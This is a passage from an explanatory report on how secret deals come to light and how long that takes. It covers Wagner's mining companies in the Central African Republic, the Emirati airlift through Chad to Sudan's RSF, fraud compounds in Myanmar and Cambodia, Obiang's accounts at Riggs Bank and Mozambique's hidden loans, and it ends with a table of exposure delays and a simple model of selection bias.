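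Three Russian journalists, Orkhan Dzhemal, Alexander Rastorguyev and Kirill Radchenko, went to the Central African Republic in July 2018 to make a film about Wagner. Guards turned them away from its training base in a former palace at Berengo. On 30 July gunmen killed all three on a road north of the town of Sibut. Central African and Russian officials blamed robbers.

The Dossier Center, an investigative group funded by the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, reported in 2019 that a Central African gendarme had followed the journalists and had been in regular phone contact with a man linked to Prigozhin. Khodorkovsky was not a neutral party, because he had also paid for the journalists' trip. Call records are evidence of contact regardless of who funds the investigation, but they do not prove that anyone ordered the killings.

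The murders drew far more attention to Wagner. They also showed how dangerous it was for reporters to visit the mines, which gave later investigators more reason to work from documents and satellite images.

The main company to trace was Lobaye Invest, which appeared in the Central African Republic in late 2017 and obtained permits to explore for gold and diamonds in 2018. Reporters connected its managers with M Finans, a St Petersburg company in Prigozhin's network. The Ndassima mine had belonged to Axmin, a Canadian company, until the government withdrew its rights in 2019 and Midas Ressources, a little-known firm, took over. Satellite images later showed new pits and processing equipment there.

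| Date | What became public | Time since the first arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Russia confirms that it has sent instructors | Two months |
| August 2019 | CNN connects Lobaye Invest with Prigozhin's network and the training of soldiers | 19 months |
| September 2020 | The US Treasury sanctions Lobaye Invest and M Finans | Two years and eight months |
| June 2021 | The UN sanctions panel accuses Russian instructors of killings and looting | Three years and five months |
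| June 2023 | The US Treasury sanctions Midas Ressources and Diamville, a diamond and gold trader | Five years and five months |

The last delay is a little shorter than it looks, because Midas took over Ndassima well after the first fighters arrived. The American sanctions notices name the companies and put the value of Ndassima's gold at more than $1 billion, but even they do not show how Wagner and Touadéra's government divided the proceeds.

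The Sentry, an American organisation that traces the money behind wars, published *Architects of Terror* in June 2023. It had interviewed Central African soldiers and others, some of whom described orders to kill people living around mining sites. A satellite image might show a burnt village beside a growing mine, but connecting the fire with the mine would take a witness. The Sentry concluded that Wagner had helped Touadéra stay in power while taking control of the army and much of the country's mineral wealth.

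Touadéra's benefit was the fighters he needed, so it was easier to see than a bribe would have been. The flights, permits and pictures of mines cannot show whether he or his associates also received money.

### The airfield at Amdjarass

Amdjarass is a small town in eastern Chad, near Sudan's Darfur region. In April 2023 war broke out in Sudan between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. When the RSF failed to take the capital quickly, the United Arab Emirates probably looked for a way to supply the group, and Chad was the natural choice, according to Small Arms Survey's *Sudan heads for war*. A UN arms embargo had covered Darfur since 2004.

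On 14 June 2023 Chad's transitional president, Mahamat Déby, visited Abu Dhabi and signed five agreements on military and security cooperation, energy and geology. About a week later, Il-76 cargo planes began to appear in satellite images of Amdjarass. In *The UAE airlift to Amdjarass, Chad* (2023), posted on 4 July, a flight tracker counted 10 flights in the month before the visit, none between 11 and 20 June, and more than 20 in the two or three weeks after it. Outsiders thus noticed the airlift almost as soon as it began. The dates suggest that Déby and his hosts discussed the airlift, but not what either side promised.

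The Emirates said the planes were bringing aid, in particular for a field hospital for Sudanese refugees. In a letter to the UN sanctions panel on Sudan, they acknowledged 122 flights, listed the tonnage of supplies and invited the experts to visit the hospital, according to Sudan War Monitor's *Full Text*. Flight trackers doubted that one hospital needed so many planes. Their doubt was reasonable, but a suspicious number of flights is only a reason to look for better evidence.

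The panel found some evidence by interviewing people in eastern Chad and Darfur. It called the arms allegations credible in its January report (United Nations, 2024). Several sources said crews unloaded weapons and ammunition from the planes several times a week. Convoys of one to three trucks then left through the airport's western gate with an armed escort and drove to the border. There the RSF took over the cargo and moved it to a base at Zuruk, in North Darfur.

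The panel also reported that in August 2023 the RSF began using howitzers, combat drones and anti-aircraft missiles that it had not used in Darfur before. That fits the witnesses' account, but the RSF had other supply routes through Libya and elsewhere. Some sources belonged to local armed groups, which might have had their own reasons for accusing the Emirates or the RSF.

The panel put its findings to both governments on 14 December 2023. The Emirates replied a week later. According to the panel, the reply denied any involvement in arms shipments, but Sudan War Monitor read it as avoiding a specific denial. Chad had not replied by 22 December.

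A year later Reuters identified 170 flights towards Amdjarass since the start of the war, according to The New Arab's *UAE flights flood airstrip, UN says supplies weapons to Sudan rebels*. It confirmed that at least 86 had taken off in the Emirates, but gaps in the tracking data left the origin of the others uncertain. The Emirates' government had already admitted to 122 flights, more than the open sources had confirmed.

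The Eastleigh Voice's *UAE flights head to airstrip that UN suspects supplies arms* reports that about three-quarters of the 86 flights were run by airlines that UN experts had previously accused of taking Emirati weapons to a Libyan warlord. According to the same article, Emirati delegates at private meetings in Washington stopped denying support for the RSF after American officials showed them intelligence. If the account is accurate, this is stronger evidence than a flight track, but the public can't inspect the intelligence.

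### Why UN reports on the flights differed

In November 2024 the sanctions panel sent the Council's sanctions committee a 14-page paper on the flights. The *Guardian* published details the following April. The panel had tracked 24 Il-76 landings at Amdjarass in 2024, according to The New Arab's *UAE accused of fuelling Sudan war*. Sudan Tribune reports that planes had disappeared from radar in ways that raised "questions of possible covert operations". But the panel could not verify the cargo and thought it "premature to infer" an arms network from the flights. Middle East Eye dates the paper to November 2024. Sudan Tribune dates it to November 2023, which can't be right if the paper counts landings in 2024.

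The panel left this material out of its main report, which the Council's president forwarded with a letter (United Nations, *Letter dated 14 April 2025 from the President of the Security Council*, 2025). The United Arab Emirates (2025) then told the Council that the report made no findings against it. People who read only the main report might have thought the panel had cleared the country, but the panel had told the committee that it had suspicions it could not prove.

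The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the panel relied in January 2024 on people who described weapons being unloaded, while the later paper assessed what flight data could prove. The same runway can also serve both a field hospital and an arms route. On this evidence, the RSF very probably received weapons through Amdjarass, but outsiders cannot tell which planes carried them or how many carried only aid.

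The route has also shifted. According to NDTV, two Ilyushin planes that had each made at least six trips from the Emirates to Amdjarass later landed at Kufrah in Libya. Libya Security Monitor's *UAE reportedly struggling to maintain air bridge to RSF in Sudan* (2026) reports that suspicious cargo flights between the Emirates and Libya then fell from 20 in January 2026 to 6 in February and none in March. Satellite images suggested that supplies might be taking a longer route through Chad to avoid drone strikes. A fall in recorded flights can therefore mean less traffic, a different route or better concealment.

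Three old Boeing 727s that began arriving in N'Djamena, Chad's capital, in November 2024 were probably flown in secret after that. Tracking websites recorded no further movement by any of them, but Reuters used satellite images, mobile phone data and a video to follow them to RSF hubs in Sudan and Libya (Lewis, Levinson and Dziadosz, 2026, *Boeings identified in Reuters report carried weapons for Sudanese paramilitary*). Reuters could establish little about the cargo. The sanctions panel's draft report cited two eyewitnesses in Nyala, the RSF's main base in Darfur, and communications from two governments. All four sources said the planes had carried fighters and military equipment.

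An owner of the company that bought two of the Boeings said the company had never had any connection with the RSF and that, to the best of his knowledge, the reports of the landings were false. Chad's civil aviation authority said none of the planes had permission to operate from the country and that it did not manage military flights. The foreign minister said questions about the planes were subject to defence secrecy. The planes had operated from the military part of the capital's airport, so it is hard to believe that nobody in Chad's government knew about them.

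Investigators also learned more about the people the Emirates had allegedly helped to send. *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea 2026), a Human Rights Watch report, presents evidence that Global Security Services Group, an Abu Dhabi company, hired hundreds of Colombians who went to fight alongside the RSF. In its draft, the panel considered estimates of 1,500 to 2,000 men credible. Emirati officials said they had investigated the company and cleared it.

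In September 2026 a separate UN fact-finding mission concluded that people and companies linked to the Emirates "played a significant role" in recruiting, paying and transporting foreign fighters for the RSF (Mcneil, 2026, *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan*). The mission's standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well short of criminal proof. The mission also matched weapons in RSF areas with types that the Emirates had bought, including Chinese AH-4 howitzers and FK-2000 air defence systems (Sudan Tribune, 2026). Amnesty International had reported in 2025 that the Emirates were the only known foreign buyer of the AH-4, so this match is stronger evidence than a match with a common rifle would be.

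The Emirates rejected the mission's findings and said they had supplied no arms and had complied with all sanctions (Ata, 2026, *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*).

When the Security Council extended the sanctions panel's mandate in 2025, it asked for the final report by July 2026 (United Nations, 2025). Reuters expected publication in September. In October an adviser to Sudan's army-led government said Council members had had the report since 13 July and blamed Emirati pressure for the delay, according to allAfrica's *UK Call to Publish Darfur Experts' Report Raises Questions Over Military Exports* (2026). He also said Britain had called for publication. His government is fighting the RSF, so his claim is weak evidence of Emirati pressure.

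In early November journalists were still working from confidential copies. WardheerNews' *Leaked UN report 'establishes conclusively' that UAE hired Colombian mercenaries* (2026) reprints one such story, whose headline is much firmer than anything the panel wrote about Amdjarass in 2024. allAfrica's *UN Report Says UAE Firm Hired Colombian Mercenaries to Fight in Sudan* (2026) notes that the Emirates had a candidate for UN secretary-general at the time. They therefore had another reason to dislike the publicity. PassBlue's *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War* (2026) says they answered the report with a long denial.

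More than three years after the first flights, outsiders know a good deal about the aircraft, the fighters and the weapons, but they still don't know what, if anything, Déby's government received for the use of its airfields.

### Fraud compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia

Online-fraud compounds need buildings, electricity, fast internet and protection from the police. People inside pose as romantic partners or investment advisers and persuade strangers abroad to send money. Many came for a job that did not exist, and guards hold them by force.

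The compounds are too big to hide. In *Scamland Myanmar* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute used satellite images to count those on Myanmar's border with Thailand. It found 11 at the time of the military coup in February 2021 and 27 in 2025. On average, the compounds had grown by 5.5 hectares a month, or about eight football pitches.

A dormitory with barred windows can look much like a hotel or a factory from above, so a count of this kind depends on testimony about what happens inside. Amnesty International interviewed 58 survivors for its 2025 report on Cambodia, identified 53 compounds and listed another 45 places as suspicious. The survivors had escaped or been released, so Amnesty could easily have missed compounds that nobody had left.

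Investigators can also track the compounds through their supplies. Those on the Myanmar side of the border bought much of their electricity from Thailand, which cut off power, fuel and internet connections to five border areas in February 2025. Operators turned to generators and Starlink, the satellite internet service run by SpaceX. That October, Agence France-Presse published pictures of dishes crowded on compound roofs, and SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected fraud sites in Myanmar. Images showed that construction had continued at several sites after the power cut.

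Thailand was selling the electricity that crossed the border, so Thai officials could have known for years how much there was. But they could not have told a fraud compound from a casino by its meter readings, and cutting the supply also left ordinary residents and hospitals without power.

Myanmar's compounds have armed protection. Around the town of Myawaddy, much of it comes from a Karen militia under Saw Chit Thu, which joined the army's border forces in 2010 and later renamed itself the Karen National Army. When the US Treasury sanctioned the militia in May 2025, it said the group leased land to criminal organisations, sold them utilities and provided security. The militia has denied involvement in the fraud. If the Treasury is right, the arrangement was an ordinary commercial one, and the militia would have lost a steady income by closing the sites.

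In Cambodia, people in government allegedly provided some of the protection. The United States sanctioned Ly Yong Phat, a senator and businessman, in September 2024 over forced labour at a resort he owned. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, with running compounds and bribing officials. Chen had advised two Cambodian prime ministers. The prosecutors said his associates kept records of bribes, and that one payment bought a yacht worth more than $3 million for an unnamed official. They also moved to confiscate bitcoin then worth about $15 billion. The Prince Group denied wrongdoing.

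Satellites could not have shown who received the yacht or what was in the bribe ledgers. As in the Gertler case, American investigators learned much more about the payments than outsiders had.

Publicity did little to stop the business. Researchers described the casino city of Shwe Kokko and its militia partners in 2020, and by 2022 journalists had published survivors' accounts from KK Park, a large compound near Myawaddy, and from Sihanoukville in Cambodia. Cambodian police raided some sites in 2022, but operators reopened or moved. Myanmar's army did not raid KK Park until October 2025. It then blew up some buildings, but satellite images showed many others still standing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, and thousands of people left compounds that month.

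The raids are poor evidence that operators had lost their protection. A government can close a famous site to satisfy foreign critics and leave nearby ones alone, and staff with laptops and phones can start again in another building. Observers need to watch nearby sites for months after a crackdown to judge it.

### Owners, contracts and payments

An image of a new dormitory doesn't show who owns it, what the lease says or who collects the rent, so investigators who want names usually turn to company records. Reuters, for example, used them to identify the two owners of Contractor Airways, the South African company that bought two of the Boeings. Reuters found no sign that any authority had accused the American co-owner or his companies of wrongdoing.

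Operators can respond by setting up a new company. *Le Monde* found that one cargo plane flying towards Ethiopia with its transponder off had previously belonged to Gewan Airways, which has links to a conglomerate controlled by a brother of the Emirati president. An Emirati had set up the plane's new operator, Invicta Air Cargo, in the Central African Republic in 2025. Invicta's website led back to Gewan, according to The New Arab's *UAE accused of using covert arms routes to Sudan's RSF*. A shared website or office is a good lead, but it doesn't prove who owns the new company.

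A register of beneficial owners should show who ultimately owns a company, and for a few years the European Union required its members to open theirs to the public. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that rule in a case from Luxembourg. The judges held that public access to owners' details seriously interfered with privacy and went further than fighting money laundering strictly required. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed public access within days, and other countries followed.

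The judges had reason to see a danger, because a public list of wealthy people can help a kidnapper or a fraudster. They also accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. But an investigator who must apply for access can browse less freely, and much of this work consists of searching for one name and coming across another.

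A 2024 EU directive required member states to give people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, access to their registers by 10 July 2026. Registers normally have 12 working days to decide on an application. That is a short wait for someone investigating one firm, but investigating a chain of companies in several countries may require several applications.

The American register was never public. From January 2024 the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, which could share this with law enforcement and, in some cases, banks. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so that only foreign companies registered to do business there had to report. If a foreign official hides money behind a Delaware company, the company no longer has to report him to the Treasury as its owner.

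Britain still lets anyone search its register for free, and Denmark and Latvia kept theirs open after the European ruling. Since November 2025 Britain has required new directors and owners to verify their identity. Its register lists people who hold more than 25 per cent of a company, so none of four partners with exactly a quarter each would be listed unless one controlled the company in some other way. Verification proves only that the named person exists, so a minister can still hold shares through a cousin or driver.

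The British Virgin Islands, home to Pentler and the Gertler-linked Emerald Star, said in 2025 that it would open its ownership records only to people who could show a legitimate interest. Such a rule lets reporters ask about a company they already suspect, but it doesn't help if they have only a photograph of an unfamiliar building and no company name.

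## Records opened by legislatures, auditors and creditors

A reporter has to ask a registrar for an owner's name, but a senator can use a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or give evidence, to make a bank hand over its files. Lenders and arbitrators have weaker powers. A lender can withhold the next payment until it has seen the accounts, and arbitrators can infer that a document a party refuses to produce would hurt that party's case. Senators, lenders and arbitrators usually discover secret deals while investigating something else, such as whether a bank obeys the law or a borrower can repay.

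### The president's bank in Washington

Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea, a small West African country, by overthrowing his uncle in 1979. American companies found large oil reserves there in the 1990s. Output rose from 17,000 barrels a day in 1996 to more than 220,000 by early 2003, but most people still lived on about a dollar a day. Obiang declared the fate of the oil money a state secret.

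Much of it went to Riggs Bank in Washington, which had long specialised in serving embassies. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004) dates the relationship to 1995, when Equatorial Guinea opened its first accounts. In January 1996 the country opened another to receive the oil companies' payments. Withdrawals from that account needed the signatures of Obiang and either his son or his nephew. By 2003 the country was the bank's largest client, with balances of $400 million to $700 million across more than 60 accounts and certificates of deposit.

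In 2001 Obiang asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for help with an economic plan, but the talks broke down because his government would not provide detailed data on oil revenue. That October the IMF urged him to disclose the country's foreign bank holdings. He had little reason to comply, because his oil income was growing and he could do without the IMF's help.

The secret came out partly through a slip by the country's ambassador, Obiang's brother-in-law, who mentioned Riggs during a talk at a Washington think tank late in 2002. Three people who attended told Silverstein, a *Los Angeles Times* reporter, and others, including a second Guinean official, confirmed that the account existed. His article, *Oil Boom Enriches African Ruler*, appeared on 20 January 2003. It named the bank and the account manager, Simon Kareri, and put the balance at $300 million to $500 million over the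 previous two years.

Silverstein also used property records, which showed that Obiang had paid $2.6 million in cash for a mansion in Maryland and that Riggs had helped with his purchases. ICIJ's *Curious bonds oil diplomacy* had described the Obiang family's American houses in 2002. The houses and the balance could not show how much of the country's money Obiang had kept for himself. That required the bank's records, and Riggs did not return the newspaper's calls.

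### What the subpoenas produced

Later in 2003 the subcommittee began investigating whether American banks were obeying new rules against money laundering, with Riggs as its test case. Its staff obtained more than 100 boxes, folders and discs of documents. Even under subpoena, Riggs at first failed to identify some of the Guinean accounts.

The files showed that Riggs had helped Obiang set up Otong, a shell company in the Bahamas, in 1999. Between April 2000 and April 2002 the bank accepted six cash deposits for Otong totalling $11.5 million. A bank employee recalled Kareri bringing in suitcases of cash, with most of the notes still wrapped in plastic. Kareri later told regulators that Obiang kept cash to avoid salesmen with investment ideas, but in memos at the time Kareri had attributed some of the cash to property sales in Spain and France.

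Riggs reported each cash deposit to the federal government, as the law required, but it described Otong as a timber exporter, so officials could not see from the reports why the money was suspicious. Riggs did not file a separate suspicious activity report when it took the cash.

Riggs had also wired about $35 million from the oil account to two companies it knew nothing about, whose accounts were in places that protect bank secrecy. The subcommittee suspected that Obiang controlled at least one of them. When Riggs asked him in 2004, he would say only that the transfers were authorised. The Senate could force an American bank to produce its transfer records, but it had no such power over Obiang or the banks that received the money.

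The subcommittee then asked the oil companies about payments it had noticed in the files. An ExxonMobil subsidiary had begun renting a compound from Obiang's wife in March 1996 and later rented it from a company Obiang controlled. Amerada Hess had paid officials and their relatives nearly $1 million for buildings. That included $445,800 paid to a boy related to Obiang and to the boy's mother, under a lease signed when he was 14. In 2003 a court ordered Hess to pay someone else, whom it had found to be the rightful owner. According to Hess, a government minister who said the boy was his godson telephoned the judge, who withdrew the order during the call.

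In January 2004 Marathon bought land through President Obiang's company and made out the cheque, for more than $611,000, to Obiang. It had also agreed to buy a larger plot for about $1.4 million. ExxonMobil and Hess had together paid about $1 million to a security firm owned by Obiang's brother. All six companies the subcommittee examined paid for students from Equatorial Guinea to study abroad, many of them children or other relatives of officials.

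These payments were not necessarily bribes, since the companies received land, buildings and guards in return. Hess and ExxonMobil said that the brother's firm had a monopoly, and ExxonMobil added that it had paid market rates. The subcommittee concluded only that the companies "may have contributed to corrupt practices". Its documents are strong evidence that the ruling family profited personally from the oil companies, but they do not show that any particular rent or fee bought an oil licence.

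### Regulators who could have looked sooner

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised Riggs, could have examined the accounts years earlier. Its staff had found serious weaknesses in the bank's money-laundering controls since 1997, but senior officials kept accepting the bank's promises to improve. In July 2002 the OCC's chief examiner at Riggs told colleagues to keep their papers on another client, the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, out of the agency's electronic files. He accepted a job at the bank about a month later.

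The OCC examined the Guinean accounts only after Silverstein's article and the Senate's questions. In May 2004 federal regulators fined Riggs $25 million, which The Independent called a record for money-laundering offences. The bank agreed to be sold that July and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in January 2005.

Obiang suffered much less. He was still president twenty years after the Senate hearing. By May 2004 his ambassador was telling Marathon to send its embassy payments to a different bank in Maryland. Some years later Global Witness' *Secret documents reveal multi-million dollar shopping spree by African dictator's son* described American government papers which suggested that Obiang's son Teodorín had used corrupt money to buy a $35 million house in Malibu and a $33 million jet.

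### Mozambique's secret guarantees

Mozambique's secret loans were exposed because the borrower was running out of money, whereas the client in the Riggs case had plenty when its accounts were discovered.

In 2013 and 2014 three state-owned companies borrowed about $2 billion through the Swiss bank Credit Suisse and the Russian bank VTB. ProIndicus was supposed to guard the coast, Ematum to catch tuna and MAM to repair ships. People employed by or connected to the intelligence service managed the projects, and the shipbuilding group Privinvest supplied the boats. Investors knew about the $850 million that Ematum had raised by selling bonds. The government told neither the bondholders nor the public about the other two companies' loans, which came to about $1.2 billion.

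Mozambique's finance minister, Manuel Chang, had signed guarantees that made the state liable if the companies could not repay their loans. The guarantees far exceeded the limits in the country's budget laws. The Constitutional Council later ruled the loans illegal.

The government could keep the loans secret as long as somebody paid the interest, which was becoming difficult by 2015. *Hidden Debt Revelations* (Horn, Mihalyi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ematum's boats had caught less than 5 per cent of the tuna the company expected. The government asked Ematum's bondholders to accept new terms, and most had agreed by early 2016. On 3 April that year, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the undisclosed borrowing.

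Bondholders had good reason to care, because a bankrupt country's creditors share whatever it can pay. Mozambique first reported public external debt of $7.1 billion for 2014, but the figure later rose to $8.5 billion. If Mozambique could have repaid $5 billion, split in proportion to what each creditor was owed, creditors relying on the first figure would have expected about 70 cents on the dollar but received about 59.

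Some creditors already knew about the secret loans. Credit Suisse and VTB had arranged them and also collected fees for the bond restructuring. A Mozambican bank, Moza Banco, had bought a $20 million share of the ProIndicus loan. None of them had an obvious reason to tell the bondholders, who had agreed to new terms without knowing how many other creditors they would have to share repayments with.

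The government admitted the debt in stages. Africanews' *Mozambique takes steps to repair damaged IMF ties* (2016) reports that Adriano Maleiane, by then finance minister, at first spoke only of "some confusion". On 19 April, Africanews' *IMF halts aid to Mozambique over 1 billion hidden debt* (2016) reported that the IMF had held back $155 million of a loan to Mozambique of about $286 million and cancelled a visit. The prime minister flew to Washington, and on 23 April the IMF (2016) announced that the authorities had acknowledged more than $1 billion of undisclosed debt that the government had guaranteed.

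The IMF's *Key Facts on Fund's Engagement with Mozambique* puts total undisclosed borrowing at $1.4 billion, about a tenth of national output. ProIndicus and MAM had borrowed less than that, so the total must include other loans. Mozambique defaulted on its bonds in January 2017.

### What the auditors could trace

Sweden's embassy in Maputo hired Kroll, an investigations firm, to audit the three companies for Mozambique's public prosecutor. In June 2017, the prosecutor published a redacted summary, Kroll's *Independent audit related to loans contracted by ProIndicus S.A., EMATUM S.A*.

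Kroll could follow the money from the lenders to Privinvest because both sides supplied documents:

| Use of the loans | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Fees to the banks for arranging the loans | $58.8 million |
| Further fees deducted on the contractor's behalf | $140.9 million |
| Paid to Privinvest companies | $1,807.3 million |
| Total borrowed | $2,007.0 million |

The loan money went to Privinvest's accounts in the United Arab Emirates, and none went directly to the three Mozambican companies. Privinvest later sent them $18.2 million for running costs.

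Kroll also found a bank account at Moza Banco that was missing from Ematum's books. In March and September 2014 somebody had used it to pay more than $51 million in interest. The money came from the intelligence service, which had received it from an account opened at the finance ministry's request. Ematum's audited accounts for that year attributed the payments to Privinvest. The bank records contradict that explanation, which had passed an ordinary audit and hidden the fact that the state was already paying Ematum's debts.

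Kroll found out much less about what the money bought. An independent expert estimated that the boats, aircraft and other equipment were worth about $713 million less than Privinvest had invoiced. Kroll warned that this was not a reliable valuation and that documents it had not seen might explain the gap.

It also heard conflicting accounts of how $500 million of the Ematum loan was used. The finance ministry said the sum had gone into the national budget, and other official papers described it as spending on maritime security. A senior official whom the summary calls Person A said it had paid for military equipment, and offered an unsigned letter as proof. The letter's supposed author refused to sign it, and Privinvest said it had supplied no weapons. The $500 million and the $713 million may overlap, so they should not be added together.

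Person A was António Carlos do Rosário, the intelligence official who chaired all three companies. *Kroll wants UK action on Credit Suisse* (2017), from Mozambique News Reports & Clippings, reports that he confirmed this himself. When Kroll asked him for the missing records, he answered that they were "classified". Kroll could not overrule him because it relied on people to provide documents voluntarily. The man who signed the guarantees admitted that he had knowingly broken the budget laws, and said that intelligence officials had persuaded him to do it for national security.

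### From the audit to the courts

Kroll's summary did not establish whether anyone had bribed the minister. American prosecutors got further, as they had in the Gertler case. Their indictment, which became public in January 2019, quoted messages from late 2011 in which a Mozambican go-between asked a Privinvest salesman for "50 million chickens". The prosecutors said he meant $50 million in bribes.

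The criminal cases had mixed results. A New York jury acquitted the salesman, Jean Boustani, in December 2019, and some jurors said afterwards that they saw too little connection with the United States. Three former Credit Suisse bankers pleaded guilty. In 2022 a Mozambican court convicted 11 people, including Rosário and a son of Armando Guebuza, who was president when the companies borrowed the money. Another New York jury convicted Chang in August 2024, and he received eight and a half years in prison. The United States has since deported him, according to The Rio Times' *US Deported Mozambique's Ex-Finance Minister* (2026).

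Mozambique also sued Privinvest in London. Privinvest argued that its contracts required arbitration in Switzerland, which would normally have been private. In 2023 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that the bribery claims fell outside the arbitration agreements, so the evidence was heard in open court. After a 13-week trial, a High Court judge found in July 2024 that Privinvest had bribed Chang, which the company had denied.

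The judge awarded Mozambique about $825 million and protection against $1.5 billion in debts, less some $420 million it had already recovered, according to Claims Journal (2024). The net total is roughly $1.9 billion. Mozambique's lawyers, Peters & Peters, report in *‘Tuna Bonds’ Appeal Successfully Struck Out* (2026) that the Court of Appeal struck out the companies' appeal in May 2026 because they had not provided the financial security it required.

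Privinvest's owner, Iskandar Safa, had died six months before the judgment. In October 2026, more than ten years after the loans, the Court of Appeal allowed Mozambique to pursue his widow for assets from his estate, though she might still appeal, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Committed to Recovering 1.9 Billion Us Dollars* (2026).

Privinvest tried to bring a claim against Filipe Nyusi, but it never reached trial. Nyusi had been defence minister when ProIndicus borrowed its money and had since become president. English judges ruled that he was immune as a sitting head of state, and the Court of Appeal agreed in February 2024, according to Seladore Legal's *Court of Appeal upholds immunity of President of Mozambique* (2024). The judges did not decide whether he had done anything wrong.

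The old files still mattered in September 2026, when President Daniel Chapo dropped his new central bank governor a day after appointing him. Details had emerged of an investigation into the man's part in the loans, according to Africa Confidential's *Chapo’s central bank retreat revives the hidden debt ghost* (2026).

### Who needs the true accounts

| What became public | Start | Published | Exposure delay |
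|---|---|---|---|
| Obiang's control of the oil account at Riggs | January 1996 | January 2003 | Seven years |
| ExxonMobil's rent to Obiang's wife | March 1996 | July 2004 | Eight years and four months |
| Marathon's cheque to Obiang | January 2004 | July 2004 | Six months |
| The ProIndicus loan | February 2013 | April 2016 | Three years and one month |
| The MAM loan | May 2014 | April 2016 | Just under two years |
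| The bribes behind Mozambique's loans | Late 2011 | January 2019 | About seven years |

The newspaper article appeared seven to eight years after the first Riggs accounts in 1995, and the Senate report about nine years after. Marathon's cheque was exposed quickly only because the company wrote it while the Senate was already investigating. The secret loans were also exposed quickly, but that delay depended on how long Mozambique could keep up its payments. If the tuna company had made money, bondholders would not have needed new terms in 2015 and might have heard nothing about the loans for years.

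Bankers, lawyers and officials knew about both arrangements from the start but had little reason to disclose them while fees and interest kept coming in. The arrangements became hard to hide once someone outside the deal needed the true figures and could punish a refusal. The IMF asked both governments for information. Obiang could refuse, but Mozambique needed the IMF's money. Zambia's bondholders used similar leverage in 2020, when they refused to let the government delay payments, partly because they could not see what else it owed. The next year, the government admitted that it had under-reported its debts.

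Horn and colleagues studied 146 countries and found that hidden debt surfaced most often during defaults and IMF programmes. A lender's collapse can also expose secret dealings, as when bankruptcy files revealed Bhutan's bitcoin mining.

An outside actor that borrows nothing and avoids regulated banks escapes this check. When Savimbi paid Eyadema in diamonds, there was no lender to repay and no bank whose records a senator could demand. The ruler has to avoid such banks too. Obiang's suitcases of cash entered American records because he wanted to keep the money in Washington. If he had kept it in a safe in his own capital, it would have been beyond the Senate's reach. A ruler who wants a house in Maryland will probably have to use a bank or sign a deed there, but one who is paid in weapons or bodyguards doesn't have to do either.

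## How many secret deals are found, and after how long

Thirteen secret arrangements, including Mobutu's certificates and the airlift through Chad, took between a few weeks and more than eight years to become public. Each delay ends when evidence of the fact in that row was first published, though that fact may be only part of a larger deal.

| Arrangement | Start | Exposure | Delay | First kind of evidence | What followed |
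|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati airlift through Chad (flights only) | May or June 2023 | July 2023 | Under two months | Flight tracks and satellite images | Flights continued, partly by other routes |
| Liberia's contract with WAMCO | January 2005 | March 2005 | Eight weeks | Unsigned copy of the contract | Donors suspended money |
| Wagner's companies in the Central African Republic | January 2018 | August 2019 | 19 months | Press investigation | American sanctions from 2020 |
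| Gertler's Congolese mine purchases | January 2010 | November 2011 | 22 months | Leaked documents | American sanctions in 2017 |
| The ProIndicus loan in Mozambique | February 2013 | April 2016 | Three years and one month | Press report during a debt crisis | The IMF withheld money; Mozambique defaulted |
| Mobutu's certificates for UNITA | 1994 or 1995 | March 2000 | Five to six years | Defectors' testimony | Nothing for Mobutu, who had already fallen |
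| Bribes to Marshallese legislators | 2016 | September 2022 | About six years | American indictment | Two guilty pleas |
| Eyadema's help for UNITA | Late 1993 | March 2000 | Just over six years | Defectors' testimony | Eyadema stayed president |
| BSGR's payments to Mamadie Touré | February 2006 | April 2013 | About seven years | Contracts and recordings | Guinea cancelled the mining rights; Swiss convictions |
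| Samherji's alleged bribes in Namibia | About 2012 | November 2019 | About seven years | An insider's documents | Two ministers resigned; no verdict yet |
| Bribes behind Mozambique's loans | Late 2011 | January 2019 | About seven years | American indictment | Convictions in two countries |
| Payments to Kabila's circle through BGFIBank | 2013 | November 2021 | About eight years | Leaked bank records | Call for an inquiry |
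| ExxonMobil's rent to Obiang's wife | March 1996 | July 2004 | Eight years and four months | Subpoenaed bank files | Obiang stayed president |

The median delay is about six years, but delays varied with what was exposed. The five fastest exposures concerned flights, a contract, a network of companies, some mine sales and a loan. The other eight concerned what rulers, officials or their families received, and all of them took at least five years, although part of the BGFIBank story came out after three. For example, the sales of mines to Gertler were public within two years, but American prosecutors did not publish their allegations of bribery until September 2016, more than six years after he bought the mines.

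The table is not a random sample of secret deals. Its cases are well documented, usually because a court, a parliament or the United Nations took an interest. A deal that one local newspaper exposed and everyone then forgot would be hard to include. The cases also overlap, since UNITA accounts for two rows and Mozambique's loans for two more. The proportions are therefore meaningless. The fact that two of the thirteen rows rest on defectors doesn't mean defectors expose 15 per cent of deals. The selection effect also applies, since every deal in the table came out.

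### What the exposed deals can't tell us

A little arithmetic shows how much the missing deals matter. Suppose a deal has the same chance, h, of coming out in every year that it stays secret. The chance that it stays secret for one year is 1 − h, and the chance that it stays secret for t years is (1 − h)^t. The chance of exposure within t years is therefore:

1 − (1 − h)^t

If the chance of exposure, h, is 10 per cent a year, a deal has a 41 per cent chance of coming out within five years, 65 per cent within ten and 88 per cent within twenty. The average delay is 1/h, or ten years.

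Suppose that rulers made a hundred such deals ten years ago and a researcher collects all those that have come out. There are about 65 of them, and they took an average of about 4.6 years to come out, less than half the true average of ten years. The researcher's average is too low because it leaves out the 35 deals that are still secret. Since the yearly chance of exposure never changes, those deals will take another ten years on average, or twenty in total. For all hundred deals to average ten years, the 65 exposed ones must therefore average about 4.6.

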